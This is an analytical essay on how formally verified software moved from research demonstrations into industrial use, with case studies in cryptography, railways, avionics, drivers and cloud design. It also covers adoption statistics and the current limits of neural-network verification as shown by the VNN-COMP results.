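A cryptographic function usually has an exact mathematical definition, so all correct implementations return the same result for the same input. The definition also rarely changes. SHA-256, which computes a short fingerprint of a file, dates from 2001. Developers can therefore replace the old code with verified code behind the same interface, run the existing tests and ship it. Users have no reason to notice unless the new code is slower.

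The functions are also very hard to test thoroughly. Curve25519, a method for agreeing on a secret key over an open network, works with remainders after division by the prime 2²⁵⁵ − 19. Division is slow, so programmers use a shortcut, which also works for a small prime such as 13, or 2⁴ − 3. Dividing 16 by 13 leaves 3, so we can replace every 16 in a number with a 3 without changing the remainder:

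1. To multiply 11 by 9, start with the ordinary product, 99.
2. Split off the sixteens: 99 = 6 × 16 + 3. Replace each 16 with 3, which gives 6 × 3 + 3 = 21.
3. Repeat: 21 = 1 × 16 + 5, which gives 3 + 5 = 8.
4. If the result is 13 or more, subtract 13. Here it is 8, so nothing changes. (As a check, 99 = 7 × 13 + 8.)

A program that leaves out the last step is wrong only if the result before that step is 13, 14 or 15. Those are three of the 16 possible four-bit values, so a few tests would probably reveal the mistake. For 2²⁵⁵ − 19, the same mistake affects only 19 of the 2²⁵⁵ possible values, and random testing would almost certainly miss it. Real code also has to split each number over several machine words and carry digits between them. In 2017, the developers of the programming language Go fixed a carry error in their code for another curve. An attacker could have used that error to extract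 a secret key step by step.

HACL* is a library of verified functions that researchers at Inria, Microsoft Research and elsewhere wrote in F*, a programming language with proof tools. They translate the verified code into C. The proofs cover correctness and memory safety, and show that secret data doesn't influence which branch the program takes or which memory address it reads. This prevents the most common timing leaks. Huang and colleagues list less than one person-year of effort for HACL*, which presumably excludes work on F* itself.

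Mozilla shipped HACL*'s Curve25519 code in Firefox in November 2017, the same year the main HACL* paper was published. On 64-bit machines, it was faster than the code it replaced. The Linux kernel and Python later adopted HACL* code.

Fiat-Crypto, from MIT, generates code for the arithmetic in the example above. Developers supply a prime and the processor's word size, and it produces specialised code with a proof in Rocq. Google adopted this code for BoringSSL, Chrome's cryptographic library, in 2018, a year before the main paper appeared. The proof covers the arithmetic but not the protocols that use it. Fiat-Crypto and HACL* both normally rely on an ordinary C compiler, and HACL* also relies on its translator to C.

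Amazon verified code that it was already using. Its s2n library implements TLS, the protocol that protects web connections. Amazon worked with the company Galois to prove that the library's code for HMAC, a method for detecting altered messages, matches a formal specification. The proof reruns automatically whenever someone changes the code. By 2017, s2n handled all encrypted traffic for S3, Amazon's storage service.

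Based on figures in the survey by Huang and colleagues, the s2n proofs took more than four person-years per thousand lines of code, about three times as much as the seL4-specific proof. Amazon could spare this much effort because it needed to prove only a few hundred lines, leaving most of the library without such a proof.

### Refinement on the Paris metro

In the B method, which Jean-Raymond Abrial introduced in the early 1990s, engineers start from a specification and turn it into code in small steps, with a proof for each step. This process is called refinement. Suppose that the software has to assign a platform to an arriving train, and that at least one platform is free:

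1. The specification treats the free platforms as a set and says only that the program returns a member of it.
2. The first refinement returns the lowest-numbered member. To justify this, engineers must prove that the lowest-numbered free platform is a free platform, which is trivial.
3. The second refinement replaces the set with an array of true/false values and searches it from the first entry. Now they must prove that the array always agrees with the set, that the search never runs past the end, and that the first "true" it finds belongs to the lowest-numbered free platform.
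4. A translator turns the result into Ada, a programming language common in safety-critical systems.

If the programmer mistakenly starts the search at the second entry, the proof in step 3 fails, because the first platform might be the only free one. The B tools generate the statements to be proved, called proof obligations, and try to prove them automatically. Engineers have to deal with the ones the tools can't prove.

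Ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues (2026), in *A History of Formal Methods in Railways*, give figures for two driverless lines:

| | Paris Metro Line 14 | Roissy airport shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of B | 115,000 | 183,000 |
| Proof obligations | 27,800 | 43,610 |
| Share proved by hand | 8.1% (about 2,250) | 3.3% (about 1,440) |

The shuttle had more software but needed fewer manual proofs, so the tools or the engineers' use of them had improved. Neither project used unit tests (tests of individual pieces of code) on the safety-critical components. Engineers tested only how the parts worked together and how the complete system behaved.

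The method then spread to other cities. Siemens used it for the Canarsie Line of the New York subway, where trains with and without the new equipment shared the tracks. The Siemens team concluded that the whole development, including certification, had cost less than a conventional one. This is the team's own assessment, but it is encouraging because they had first seen the method as an extra burden. Alstom's URBALIS 400, a control system that also uses B, runs on more than 100 lines worldwide.

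These proofs still left a specification gap. For the part of URBALIS 400 that controls train movements from the trackside, the B proofs could not show that the algorithm itself keeps trains safe. Engineers had to build a separate model connecting the train positions the software calculates with the actual ones. They used Event-B, which extends B to whole systems.

Wrong data about the track can also make correct software unsafe. Siemens tested an automatic data checker on a data set with three deliberately planted errors, and it found four. According to ter Beek and colleagues, checking configuration data with B is now standard practice in railway projects worldwide. This puts the technique at step 4, although the proofs on Line 14 had already replaced unit tests in 1998. Outside railways, industry's use of B for software has declined, partly because it requires so much expertise and proof.

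The Paris transport operator RATP introduced another kind of proof more cautiously. In 2009, it tried an automatic prover alongside the usual tests on line 3bis's interlocking, the system that sets switches and signals so that two trains can't get conflicting routes. It later used the prover in production on lines 1, 4, 8 and 12.

### Run-time errors at Airbus

Astrée, which a group around Patrick Cousot in Paris began developing in 2001, checks flight software only for run-time errors, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of an array. It doesn't try to prove that the software steers the aircraft correctly. Airbus didn't need to write a specification, because the rules of C already define most of these errors.

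The main difficulty was false alarms. Take this fragment, in which x can be any whole number from 0 to 10:

```
y = x;
z = x - y;
r = 100 / (z + 5);
```

An analysis that stores only a range for each variable calculates that z lies between −10 and 10, and warns that z + 5 could be zero. If it also records that x and y are equal, it can calculate that z is 0, and the alarm disappears. Early versions of the tool raised more than a thousand false alarms on Airbus's code. The developers added methods for the patterns they found in that code, such as digital filters, until no false alarms remained.

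In 2003, the analysis tool Astrée took less than an hour and a half to prove that the Airbus A340's main flight-control program, 132,000 lines of C, had no run-time errors. Airbus then used Astrée for the A380, which entered service in 2007. The A340 program suited the tool unusually well because it allocated no memory while running and used no recursion. Astrée would probably raise far more alarms on a typical desktop program.

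### Driver rules at Microsoft

Device drivers connect hardware such as printers to the operating system. Companies other than Microsoft write most Windows drivers, and a faulty one can crash the whole system. Microsoft's SLAM project, which started around 2000, checked whether drivers follow the rules for calling Windows functions. For example, a driver must not release a lock that it doesn't hold, or finish while still holding one.

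```
if (busy) acquire(lock);
update(data);
if (busy) release(lock);
```

SLAM starts with a very crude model of the driver and adds detail only where it needs to:

1. Ignore all data, so that each `if` can go either way. Model checking then finds a path that acquires the lock and never releases it.
2. Check this path against the real code. It needs `busy` to be true at the first line and false at the third. If `update` never changes `busy`, this can't happen.
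3. Add the value of `busy` to the model and search again. Both tests now go the same way, and no path breaks the rule.

If `update` could change `busy`, the path from step 1 would be a real bug, and the tool would show it to the programmer. The model doesn't have to include the rest of the driver's data, which keeps the search manageable. Microsoft had written the rules once for everyone, so driver developers didn't have to learn a specification language.

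In 2006 Microsoft released the technique as Static Driver Verifier, in the development kit for Windows Vista. Microsoft later required a log of the tool's results for drivers it certified for Windows Server, which I count as step 4. The guarantee was narrow, because a driver that passed could still send the wrong data to a printer, and the analysis relied on simplified models of Windows and computer memory.

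### TLA+ designs at Amazon

Amazon's engineers used TLA+, Leslie Lamport's language for describing systems mathematically, to check designs instead of code. Many errors in cloud services come from an unlucky order of events. Suppose two servers each check whether there is a leader and, if there isn't, appoint themselves. Each server takes two steps, a check and an appointment, and the four steps can happen in six orders. In four of these, both servers check before either appoints itself, so the system ends up with two leaders. A model checker goes through every order, including these four, which a test may never produce if each server's two steps are only microseconds apart.

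Amazon began using TLA+ in 2011, on services including S3 and the database DynamoDB. In DynamoDB's design, the model checker found an error that took a sequence of 35 steps to trigger and that design reviews and testing had missed. Engineers could learn enough TLA+ in two to three weeks to get useful results. A design of a few hundred lines changes much less often than the code that implements it.

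These checks do not prove that the code follows the design, and the model checker covers only small instances, such as three servers. In the 2024 survey of industrial use by ter Beek and colleagues, the Amazon engineer Chapman stresses the value of "universal" properties, which hold for all users and configurations. Amazon uses other tools for those, including an SMT-based checker for customers' access rules. TLA+ reached step 3 as a way to find errors in designs, which is weaker than proving properties of the running service.

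### When companies stop using a method

Companies adopted some of these techniques and later stopped using them. Microsoft removed Static Driver Verifier from the driver kit for the 2024 version of Windows 11. It now directs developers to CodeQL, which searches code for known error patterns but doesn't prove that a driver follows the rules.

IBM had a similar experience with CICS, a system that banks and shops use to process transactions. From the early 1980s to 1993, IBM worked with Oxford University to specify parts of CICS in Z, a mathematical notation. The results were good, and they won a joint Queen's Award for Technological Achievement in 1992. *The Development and Deployment of Formal Methods in the UK* (Jones and Thomas, 2022) reports that four researchers connected with the work met again in 2011 and found little trace of Z still in use at IBM's laboratory.

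Jones and Thomas write that supporters inside IBM were crucial when the collaboration was at its strongest. Before the collaboration, the laboratory had let individual engineers take courses in formal methods more or less at random, so it had no group of engineers who all knew them. In Paris, the B method had a long-term customer in RATP, training programmes for new engineers, and a company (now ClearSy) that sold and maintained the tools.

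## How often did demonstrations lead to use, and which features went with it?

Nobody seems to have measured how often demonstrations of formal verification lead to use. The largest survey of verified systems covers only deployed ones. The nearest thing to a fair sample is seven pilot projects that researchers chose as test problems in the 2000s, and only one of them has a clear record of adoption. Among the better-known successes, the first product typically came about six years after the first demonstration. Most of the successes fitted into existing code or checked it without changing it, but with so few cases, this pattern could be partly luck.

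### A survey of deployed systems

Huang and colleagues circulated a questionnaire from December 2020 and received answers about 20 systems, ten of which they judged relevant. They then followed up suggestions, a public list of companies that use formal verification, and references in the literature, until they had 65 candidates. Of these, 32 met their criteria for being verified and deployed. They could confirm that 21 of those were active, meaning that people still used the system or its developers were still adding features.

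The 49% of candidates counted as deployed (32 of 65) is not the share of demonstrations that reach use. The candidates came from lists of known applications and from people who wanted to report one, so a project that its developers quietly dropped had little chance of appearing. Public release counted as deployment, so the 32 include research systems such as ExpressOS as well as the protection software of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. Seven of the 32 are in aviation, transport or nuclear power and had a customer from the start, so they are not small demonstrations.

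The figure of 21 out of 32 (66%) is a little more useful because it gives a rough survival rate. Even in a group selected for deployment, about a third of the systems had no confirmed activity, though some may have reached the end of a normal service life.

Many teams also reported limits to what they had achieved. Twenty-two relied on unverified parts. The HACL* developers, for example, chose the unverified compiler GCC over the verified CompCert because the resulting program runs faster. Fourteen teams reported performance problems, though this count includes both slow products and slow proof tools. Huang and colleagues suggest that products may be slow because developers avoid the fastest algorithms, which are harder to verify, and have less time for optimisation when they are busy with proofs. Seven teams thought an average developer would find their method difficult.

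### Seven pilot projects

In 2003, Tony Hoare proposed that computer scientists build a "verifying compiler", a tool that would automatically check whether programs are correct. The proposal grew into the Verified Software Initiative, an international research programme. *Verification and Formal Methods* (Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues, 2009) describes the programme's seven pilot projects. These projects are a fairer sample than the survey, because researchers picked them as interesting problems, not because industry had adopted the results.

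| Pilot | System | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mondex | Smart card that holds electronic money | Handwritten proofs had already earned the original card the highest level of certification. Several teams later repeated them with proof tools |
| Tokeneer | Access control for a secure room | A technical success that led to no further orders |
| File store | File system for flash memory on spacecraft | NASA adopted one version in 2006 |
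| FreeRTOS | Small, popular real-time kernel | No clear link from the pilot to a product |
| Spectrum auctions | Software for selling radio frequencies | No clear link to a product |
| Pacemaker | Older model by Boston Scientific | Partial models, no clear link to a product |
| Hypervisor | Microsoft's Hyper-V | No published complete proof, and Microsoft retired the tools |

Tokeneer is probably the clearest case of a good demonstration that changed very little. The US National Security Agency (NSA) asked the British company Praxis to show that formal methods were practical. Three part-time staff rebuilt one component of an existing system, including about 9,900 lines of core code in SPARK, in 260 person-days over a year. Independent testers found two failures, both missing items in the user manual. According to Jones and Thomas, the NSA said the team was the most productive it had ever worked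 with. But the project didn't lead to sales of the SPARK tools or to more NSA projects.

The file store did better. Rajeev Joshi and Gerard Holzmann were building a file system that would survive a sudden loss of power. NASA adopted the work for a shared spacecraft platform and planned to use it on the Mars Science Laboratory. Other groups worked on the same problem in Z, Event-B and Alloy, but mostly modelled parts of a file system.

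One of the seven pilots led to adoption, a rate of 14%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to 58%. The 14% may also understate what a demonstration aimed at customers can achieve, because four of the pilots concerned products that already existed, and Boston Scientific had released the specification of a previous-generation pacemaker, so it had no obvious need for new software. Woodcock and colleagues also surveyed 54 industrial projects and found that about half didn't report enough to judge whether formal methods had been worthwhile. They took this as a sign that companies were not running pilots with later adoption in mind.

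### The million-line target

In *Verified software*, Hoare and Misra (2005) set the research programme a target of over a million lines of mechanically verified code, in hundreds of programs and modules. They expected this to take fifteen years and more than a thousand person-years. In their manifesto *The Verified Software Initiative*, Hoare, Misra and colleagues (2007) set three aims for the fifteen years to 2022: a comprehensive theory of programming, a coherent set of tools for industrial software, and a collection of verified programs that could replace unverified ones in service.

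There seems to be no official total to compare with the target. The Verified Software Repository was to hold the code, and its website describes an evolving collection of tools and challenges. A rough substitute is the sum of the program sizes that Huang and colleagues list, which is about 1.6 million lines without Quark, a web browser that consists mostly of an unverified browser engine.

Hoare and Misra allowed code from earlier projects and proofs of limited properties, so by their rules the total amount of verified code may well have passed a million lines. That count is generous, because about 720,000 of the lines belong to five systems that predate the manifesto, and some of the line counts include proofs (CompCert) or code that nobody fully verified (Hyper-V).

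The other aims are further from completion. The survey covers 32 systems, not hundreds, and Huang and colleagues found that no single approach to verification dominates. Only a few verified programs have replaced unverified ones in service, but they include cryptographic code in Firefox and Chrome, which a very large number of people use.

Hoare and Misra deliberately postponed the educational, commercial and legal questions of transfer to industry until the scientific work was done and the tools existed. This may have been a mistake, since much of the work that brought CompCert into products had little to do with its proof. The manifesto named a different, scientific risk, that programs might vary too much for the experience of verifying one to help with the next. Huang and colleagues found some successful reuse, such as a hardware compiler that adopted part of CompCert's proof, but less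 than they thought possible.

### How long uptake took

Each lag in the table below starts at the first published demonstration. Step 3 means a product or service that people rely on, and step 4 means regulatory credit or default practice. A plus sign marks cases that had not yet reached the step in 2026.

| Case | First demonstration | Step 3 | Step 4 | Years to step 3 | Years to step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
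| Chip arithmetic | 1985 | 1996 | By 2009 | 11 | At most 24 |
| B method | Early 1990s | 1998 | 1998 | About 6 | About 6 |
| SLAM | About 2000 | 2006 | After 2006 | About 6 | Unclear |
| Astrée | 2003 | 2007 | – | 4 | – |
| CompCert | 2006 | 2017 | 2026 | 11 | 20 |
| seL4 | 2009 | By 2024 | – | At most 15 | 17+ |
| HACL* | 2017 | 2017 | – | 0 | – |
| Fiat-Crypto | 2019 | 2018 | – | −1 | – |
| Hyper-V proofs | 2009 | – | – | 17+ | – |
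| ExpressOS | 2013 | – | – | 13+ | – |
| IronFleet | 2015 | – | – | 11+ | – |
| FSCQ | 2015 | – | – | 11+ | – |
| ACAS Xu networks | 2017 | – | – | 9+ | – |

(Fiat-Crypto's lag is negative because Google adopted the code before the main paper appeared.)

The median lag of the eight cases that reached step 3 is six years. If we include the five that haven't reached it, and assume they will take longer than the median or never get there, the median rises to 11 years. Looking only at the successes therefore makes uptake seem almost twice as fast. Even 11 years is probably too short, because these are famous cases and most forgotten demonstrations never reached a product.

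The lags also depend heavily on what counts as the first demonstration. The Shape of Code's *The first commercially available claimed verified compiler* (2018), a sceptical blog post, points out that the company Computational Logic described a mechanically verified code generator in 1989. If we count from 1989, verified compilers took 28 years to reach step 3 and 37 to reach step 4. HACL*'s lag of zero measures how quickly Mozilla adopted one library, and leaves out the decades of work on proof tools that made the library possible.

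In 1985, Samuel Redwine and William Riddle estimated that software technologies in general take 15 to 20 years to become ready for popular use. They counted from the idea to the point when the technology is ready for the wider profession, which is closer to step 4 than to a first product. CompCert's 20 years is at the top of their range, and the upper limit of 24 years for chip arithmetic is slightly above it, even though both periods start from a demonstration rather than the idea. Counting from the idea makes the wait longer. Patrick and Radhia Cousot published the theory of abstract interpretation in 1977, thirty years before the Airbus A380 entered service with software checked by Astrée. Formal verification seems to have spread at about the speed of other software technologies, or somewhat more slowly.

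### Why a demonstration alone is weak evidence

As the first section showed, how far a demonstration should change a forecast depends on the likelihood ratio:

P(demonstration | later use) / P(demonstration | no later use)

If nearly every technique can produce a demonstration, both probabilities are close to 1, and so is the ratio. There is good reason to think this is true of formal verification. According to the 2007 manifesto, computer science departments reward researchers for publishing new ideas quickly, and give them much less credit for developing tools or experimenting with other people's. Researchers therefore need a working example of a new technique, but don't need anyone to adopt it.

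Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Out of 100 techniques, 10 eventually reach a product and 90 never do.

| Evidence | Among the 10 later used | Among the 90 never used | Likelihood ratio | Chance of later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers publish a small demonstration | 10 | 81 | 1.1 | 11% |
| A company's own engineers verify part of a current product | 8 | 9 | 8 | 47% |

Before seeing any evidence, we would give each technique a 10% chance of industrial use. A published demonstration raises this only to 11%, even though every successful technique had one. A company trial raises it from 10% to 47%, because few unsuccessful techniques get that far. We can't multiply the two likelihood ratios, because a technique that a company tries has usually been through a small demonstration already.

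In this example, the lack of a demonstration is stronger evidence against industrial use than a demonstration is for it. None of the nine techniques that never produced a demonstration reached a product. In reality, too, a technique that has been around for years without a working example probably has poor prospects.

We don't know the true proportion of demonstrations that led to use. The Hyper-V verification was a company trial that led to no lasting use, so even a company trial is far from conclusive evidence of later adoption.

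### Features of the successes and failures

The same reasoning applies to features that people often credit for success. The next table covers seven successes (chip arithmetic, CompCert, seL4, verified cryptography, the B method, Astrée and SLAM) and six failures (the ACAS Xu networks, Hyper-V, IronFleet, FSCQ, ExpressOS and Tokeneer). "Failure" here means only that the verification led to no known product. The grading is rough, and some entries are debatable.

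| Feature | Successes with it | Failures with it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are costly | All seven | All six |
| Short, stable specification | Chip arithmetic, cryptography, Astrée, SLAM | IronFleet, ExpressOS |
| Fits existing code or checks it as it is | Chip arithmetic, CompCert, cryptography, Astrée, SLAM | Hyper-V |
| Certification credit at first use | CompCert, B method | None |
| Mostly automatic proofs | Chip arithmetic, B method, Astrée, SLAM | ACAS Xu networks, Hyper-V, ExpressOS |
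| Makes the product faster or smaller | CompCert, cryptography | ACAS Xu networks |
| Slow-changing code | CompCert, seL4, cryptography, B method, Astrée | ACAS Xu networks, Tokeneer |

The potential for **costly errors** doesn't distinguish demonstrations that led to use from those that didn't, because researchers usually choose systems in which errors matter. That potential may still be necessary for success. It probably matters more whether the company that would pay for the proof also pays for the errors, as Intel did after the Pentium bug.

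**Existing code.** Five of the seven successes fit existing code, compared with one of the six failures, a likelihood ratio of about 4.3. *Project Everest*, a retrospective by Ahman, Bhargavan and colleagues, describes a research project that Microsoft started in 2016 explicitly to build drop-in replacements for the software behind secure web connections.

Amazon took the same approach when it rewrote its authorisation component in Dafny. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* reports that the new version behaves exactly like the old one, computes its answers three times faster, and went into production in early 2024. The rewrite took four years. Specification, proofs and implementation took a third of the effort, compilation another third, and testing and validation the rest, so even a drop-in replacement needs much more work than the proofs alone.

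The two exceptions among the successes were both used in new systems, seL4 in NIO's car and the B method on Paris Metro Line 14. Engineers building a new system can choose a verified component before they have written much code that depends on something else.

Short, stable specifications were only 1.7 times as common among the successes (four cases) as among the failures (two cases). Huang and colleagues found that systems with complicated internals but simple inputs and outputs seem easiest to verify. Apart from research prototypes, they found no application with a verified graphical interface. But ExpressOS shows that a short specification doesn't create demand.

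**Certification.** A regulator can bring about verification even when nearly every other condition is unfavourable. The software for Sizewell B already existed, had no formal specification and was about 100,000 lines long, but the British nuclear regulator still required formal verification. According to Jones and Thomas, the work ran from 1989 to 1993, involved more than 80 people at its peak and cost £7 million, largely because engineers had to translate the specifications into formal notation by hand. Huang and colleagues report that the reviewers raised about 2,000 comments. About 40% of these led to small specification changes or further checks, but there was no major problem.

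The prospect of regulation can also put companies off. Before NATS, Britain's air-traffic-control company, ordered the iFACTS system, somebody at a meeting Thomas attended objected to giving the regulator formal proofs, because the regulator might then always demand such strong evidence. NATS went ahead anyway. Tokeneer shows that meeting a standard isn't enough without a buyer. Praxis built it to the fifth of seven assurance levels in the Common Criteria, an international security standard, and exceeded that level in several areas.

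**Automation.** Automatic proofs were about as common among the failures as among the successes, so they don't seem to determine whether a technique gets used in a first product. They may matter more for how widely it spreads afterwards. In the 54 projects that Woodcock and colleagues surveyed, the use of model checking rose from 14% in the 1990s to 59% in the 2000s. The use of proof fell from 33% to 22%, though not statistically significantly. Ter Beek and colleagues say model checking appeals to industry partly because it requires little work from users.

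Practice can also bring costs down. *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods* describes how Rockwell Collins verified microcode in its AAMP5 avionics processor in 1993 and 1994, one of the company's first experiments with formal methods. Woodcock and colleagues conclude from the company's work that a one-off project costs far more than repeated projects in the same field. A company that judges formal methods by its first trial may therefore overestimate the cost of regular use.

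**Speed** gives users a reason to switch to a product even if they don't care about proofs. Verification can help make code faster, because programmers can try risky optimisations and find out whether they are correct. The HACL* developers proved the correctness of an optimised version of Curve25519 that was about 2.2% faster than the previous fastest version. The gain was small, but it removed the usual objection that verified code is slow.

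**Slow-changing code** was more common among the successes, but it may matter less than that suggests, because verifying a change can take much less time or effort than the first verification. The seL4 team reported that verifying a large new feature took less than 10% of the original effort. For iFACTS, the first run of the proof tools took three hours, while checking a small change took seconds. Both teams kept their experts and tools, however, and Huang and colleagues found that many other projects stopped verifying once the first proof was finished.

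The table also leaves out how much a technique's use depends on a few employees staying in their jobs, which is hard to grade from published papers. Even a technique with every feature in the table can have this weakness. In the early 1980s, the British telecommunications company STC trained more than 200 engineers in VDM, a formal specification method. After a change of management, two of the people who had led this work left for Praxis. IBM's use of Z faded in a similar way as supporters moved to other jobs.

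### What users and experts report

We can also check these explanations against surveys of practitioners, although most respondents already use or study formal methods. Of the 54 projects that Woodcock and colleagues examined, 92% reported better quality. The researchers called their sample highly biased because they had contacted projects they knew had used formal methods.

One case study shows that companies can benefit from formal methods without proving anything, so a forecaster who counts only proofs would miss such cases. FeliCa Networks, a Japanese company, wrote a formal specification for the firmware of a chip used in mobile phones for payments and tickets. None of the 50 to 60 people on the project knew the method beforehand. They checked the specification by reviewing it and running tests on it. The project found 440 defects in the requirements and specifications, 278 of them through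 the formal specification. The firmware then went into millions of chips.

In 2020, Hubert Garavel and colleagues asked more than 130 experts about formal methods. For *Reality Check on Formal Methods in Industry* (2025), Chiari, Camilli and colleagues put some of the same questions to seven engineers who use Dezyne, a commercial tool for embedded software. Dezyne resembles an ordinary programming language, runs a model checker automatically and generates C or C++ code. The engineers worked at companies such as Philips, ASML and Thermo Fisher.

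Five of the seven engineers (71%) thought one can assess the quality of complex systems without formal methods, compared with 42% of the experts. This might mean users are less convinced than researchers that formal methods are necessary, but with only seven engineers, the true share among users could be between 29% and 96%. The engineers prioritized practical improvements such as scalability more than the experts did, while the experts cared more about theory and new areas of application. All seven engineers said formal methods shorten the time to market.

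The engineers found it hard to express complex algorithms in Dezyne, but most could handle large systems by splitting them into components and verifying each one. One engineer described the main problem as "Am I modelling the right thing?" This specification gap remained even though the proofs were automatic.

These answers probably make the tool look better than it is, because the vendor's management selected the engineers and one of the study's authors works for the vendor. None of these surveys covers companies that considered formal methods and decided against them, though those companies would know much more about the obstacles than satisfied users do.

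### Could the pattern be luck?

The ratio of 4.3 for fitting existing code depends heavily on how we classify FSCQ. Linux could mount FSCQ much like any other file system, so we could reasonably say that it fitted existing code too. That would halve the ratio to 2.1.

We may also have overfitted, because we chose the features after seeing which cases succeeded. If a feature is unrelated to success and each of the 13 cases has it with probability one half, there is still a 2.5% chance that at least five of the seven successes and at most one of the six failures will have it. If we test seven such features, the chance that at least one looks this good is about 16%. It is easy to think of twenty features after reading a few case histories, and with that many the chance rises to about 39%.

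A better test would fix the list of features in advance. Researchers could take every verified system published at one major conference between 2009 and 2015 and grade its features using only the original paper. A second group, without seeing those grades, could then find out which step each system had reached after ten years. Huang and colleagues maintain a public list of deployed verified systems that would help identify the successes, but the researchers would have to trace the failures one at a time.

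## Can proofs about neural networks reach the size of frontier models?

Current methods can't prove a useful property of a whole frontier model, and size is only part of the problem. In 2026, the best tool in a verification competition proved all 18 properties set for an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but settled only 123 of 200 for two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each. Frontier models are also transformers, and are far larger. Nobody has formally stated the properties people most want from them, such as honesty.

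### Bounding and splitting

The leading verifiers, which have overtaken Reluplex, mostly compute bounds. They start with a range for each input and calculate, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain each unit's value. If the output's range lies within what the property allows, the property holds.

The simplest version uses intervals, which don't record how values are related. If x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1] for x − x, although the answer is always 0. The same limitation caused the false alarm in the Astrée example.

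This looseness compounds with depth. For example, a block of layers might copy its input three times, add two of the copies and subtract the third. The block returns its input unchanged, but interval arithmetic widens the range [0, 1] to [−1, 2]. After a second block the bounds are [−4, 5], and after ten blocks they are [−29,524, 29,525], although the true output still lies between 0 and 1.

The tool α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, bounds each value with linear formulas instead. In these formulas x − x cancels, so the ten blocks cause no error at all. ReLU units bring some of it back. Let x range from −1 to 1, and let the network compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is again always 0:

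1. With intervals, each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1, so the difference lies between −1 and 1.
2. With linear bounds, each ReLU lies between two straight lines. The upper line is (x + 1)/2, and the lower line is αx, where α can be any slope from 0 to 1. The difference is therefore at most (x + 1)/2 − αx.
3. The verifier searches for the slope that gives the tightest bound. Here it is α = 1/2, and the difference lies between −1/2 and 1/2.
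4. If this isn't enough to prove the property, the verifier splits the problem. For x ≥ 0 both units output x, and for x ≤ 0 both output 0. The difference is exactly 0 in both cases.

The verifier drops each case as soon as its bounds prove the property, and splits the remaining cases further. Researchers call this procedure branch and bound. The α in the tool's name stands for the slopes, and the β for a method of accounting for the splits when computing the bounds.

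A verifier can split the range of inputs instead of splitting on ReLU units. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes splitting this range into tens of thousands of pieces and computing bounds for many of them at once on a graphics processor. This suits a controller with a handful of inputs, but even a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072. Halving the range of each input once would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

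### The verification competition since 2020

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has taken place every year since 2020. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the limits within one benchmark normally add up to no more than six hours. Entrants gain 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one.

In the early years, most of the field worked on the robustness of image classifiers, the property that small changes to an image don't change its label. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) reports that methods based on over-approximation had by then handled networks of up to a million neurons. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has since added generative networks, power-grid models, malware detectors and transformers. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural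 Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) reports that α,β-CROWN could by then split cases in networks with units other than ReLUs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 edition had eight teams and 25 benchmarks. The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks.

Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track of 2026, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. Some of its results were:

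| Network | Parameters | Property | Time limit | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Label is right throughout a region around a sentence | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Label survives tiny changes to all pixels | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Label survives small changes to the image | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
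| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | Label survives small changes to the image | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Label survives changes to between one pixel and all of them | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

The overall figure of 94% makes the field look slightly better than it is, because almost a third of the instances concern the tiny sentence classifiers. A deliberately basic tool, entered as a baseline, settled 46% of all instances, though it also made 14 errors. On the other hand, the benchmarks' designers had removed many easy cases from the image and transformer sets, so the tools would do better on a random sample. The organisers also change the benchmarks from year to year, which makes it hard to measure progress by the share solved.

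One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly every instance with a known counterexample, and no tool found one in the rest, so a program that always answered "proved" would also have scored 200. ACT also gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks. Its result would be a big advance if correct, but I would wait for confirmation.

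Eight of the 13 tools made at least one such error, including one by α,β-CROWN. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the competition doesn't yet require tools to produce proofs that a separate program could check. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal.

### What parameter counts hide

OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, and Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion. That makes Kimi K2 about 7,000 times the size of VGG16 and 14 million times the size of the vision transformers in the competition. The developers of the leading closed models don't publish parameter counts.

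Parameter count is a poor measure of difficulty, so these ratios don't show how far the tools still have to go. VGG16 is about 1,900 times larger than those transformers, and the tools did far better on it. Several tools also settled every instance for a family of networks that have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. One benchmark includes networks rewritten to be harder to verify while computing exactly the same function.

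Developers can also train a network so that its robustness is easier to prove, but the network loses accuracy. Ladner and colleagues list a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, that labels 83.5% of images correctly. For 66.0% of images, α,β-CROWN could prove that the label stays correct when every pixel changes by up to 2/255 of its range. A network trained for changes of up to 8/255 labeled only 57.2% of images correctly, and the provable share at that range was 35.5%. A wider version of the first network was slightly more accurate, at 85.4%, but the provable share fell to 60.3%, and the share of checks that hit the 1,000-second time limit rose from 6.6% to 14.3%.

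The properties to be proved also differ in kind. Most image benchmarks concern small changes to one picture, while a useful guarantee for a chatbot would have to cover prompts that have nothing in common. A language model also writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A proof about a single pass through the network would be an open-loop result, like the ACAS Xu properties, but users care about the whole answer, or everything an agent does over several hours.

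### Robustness proofs for transformers

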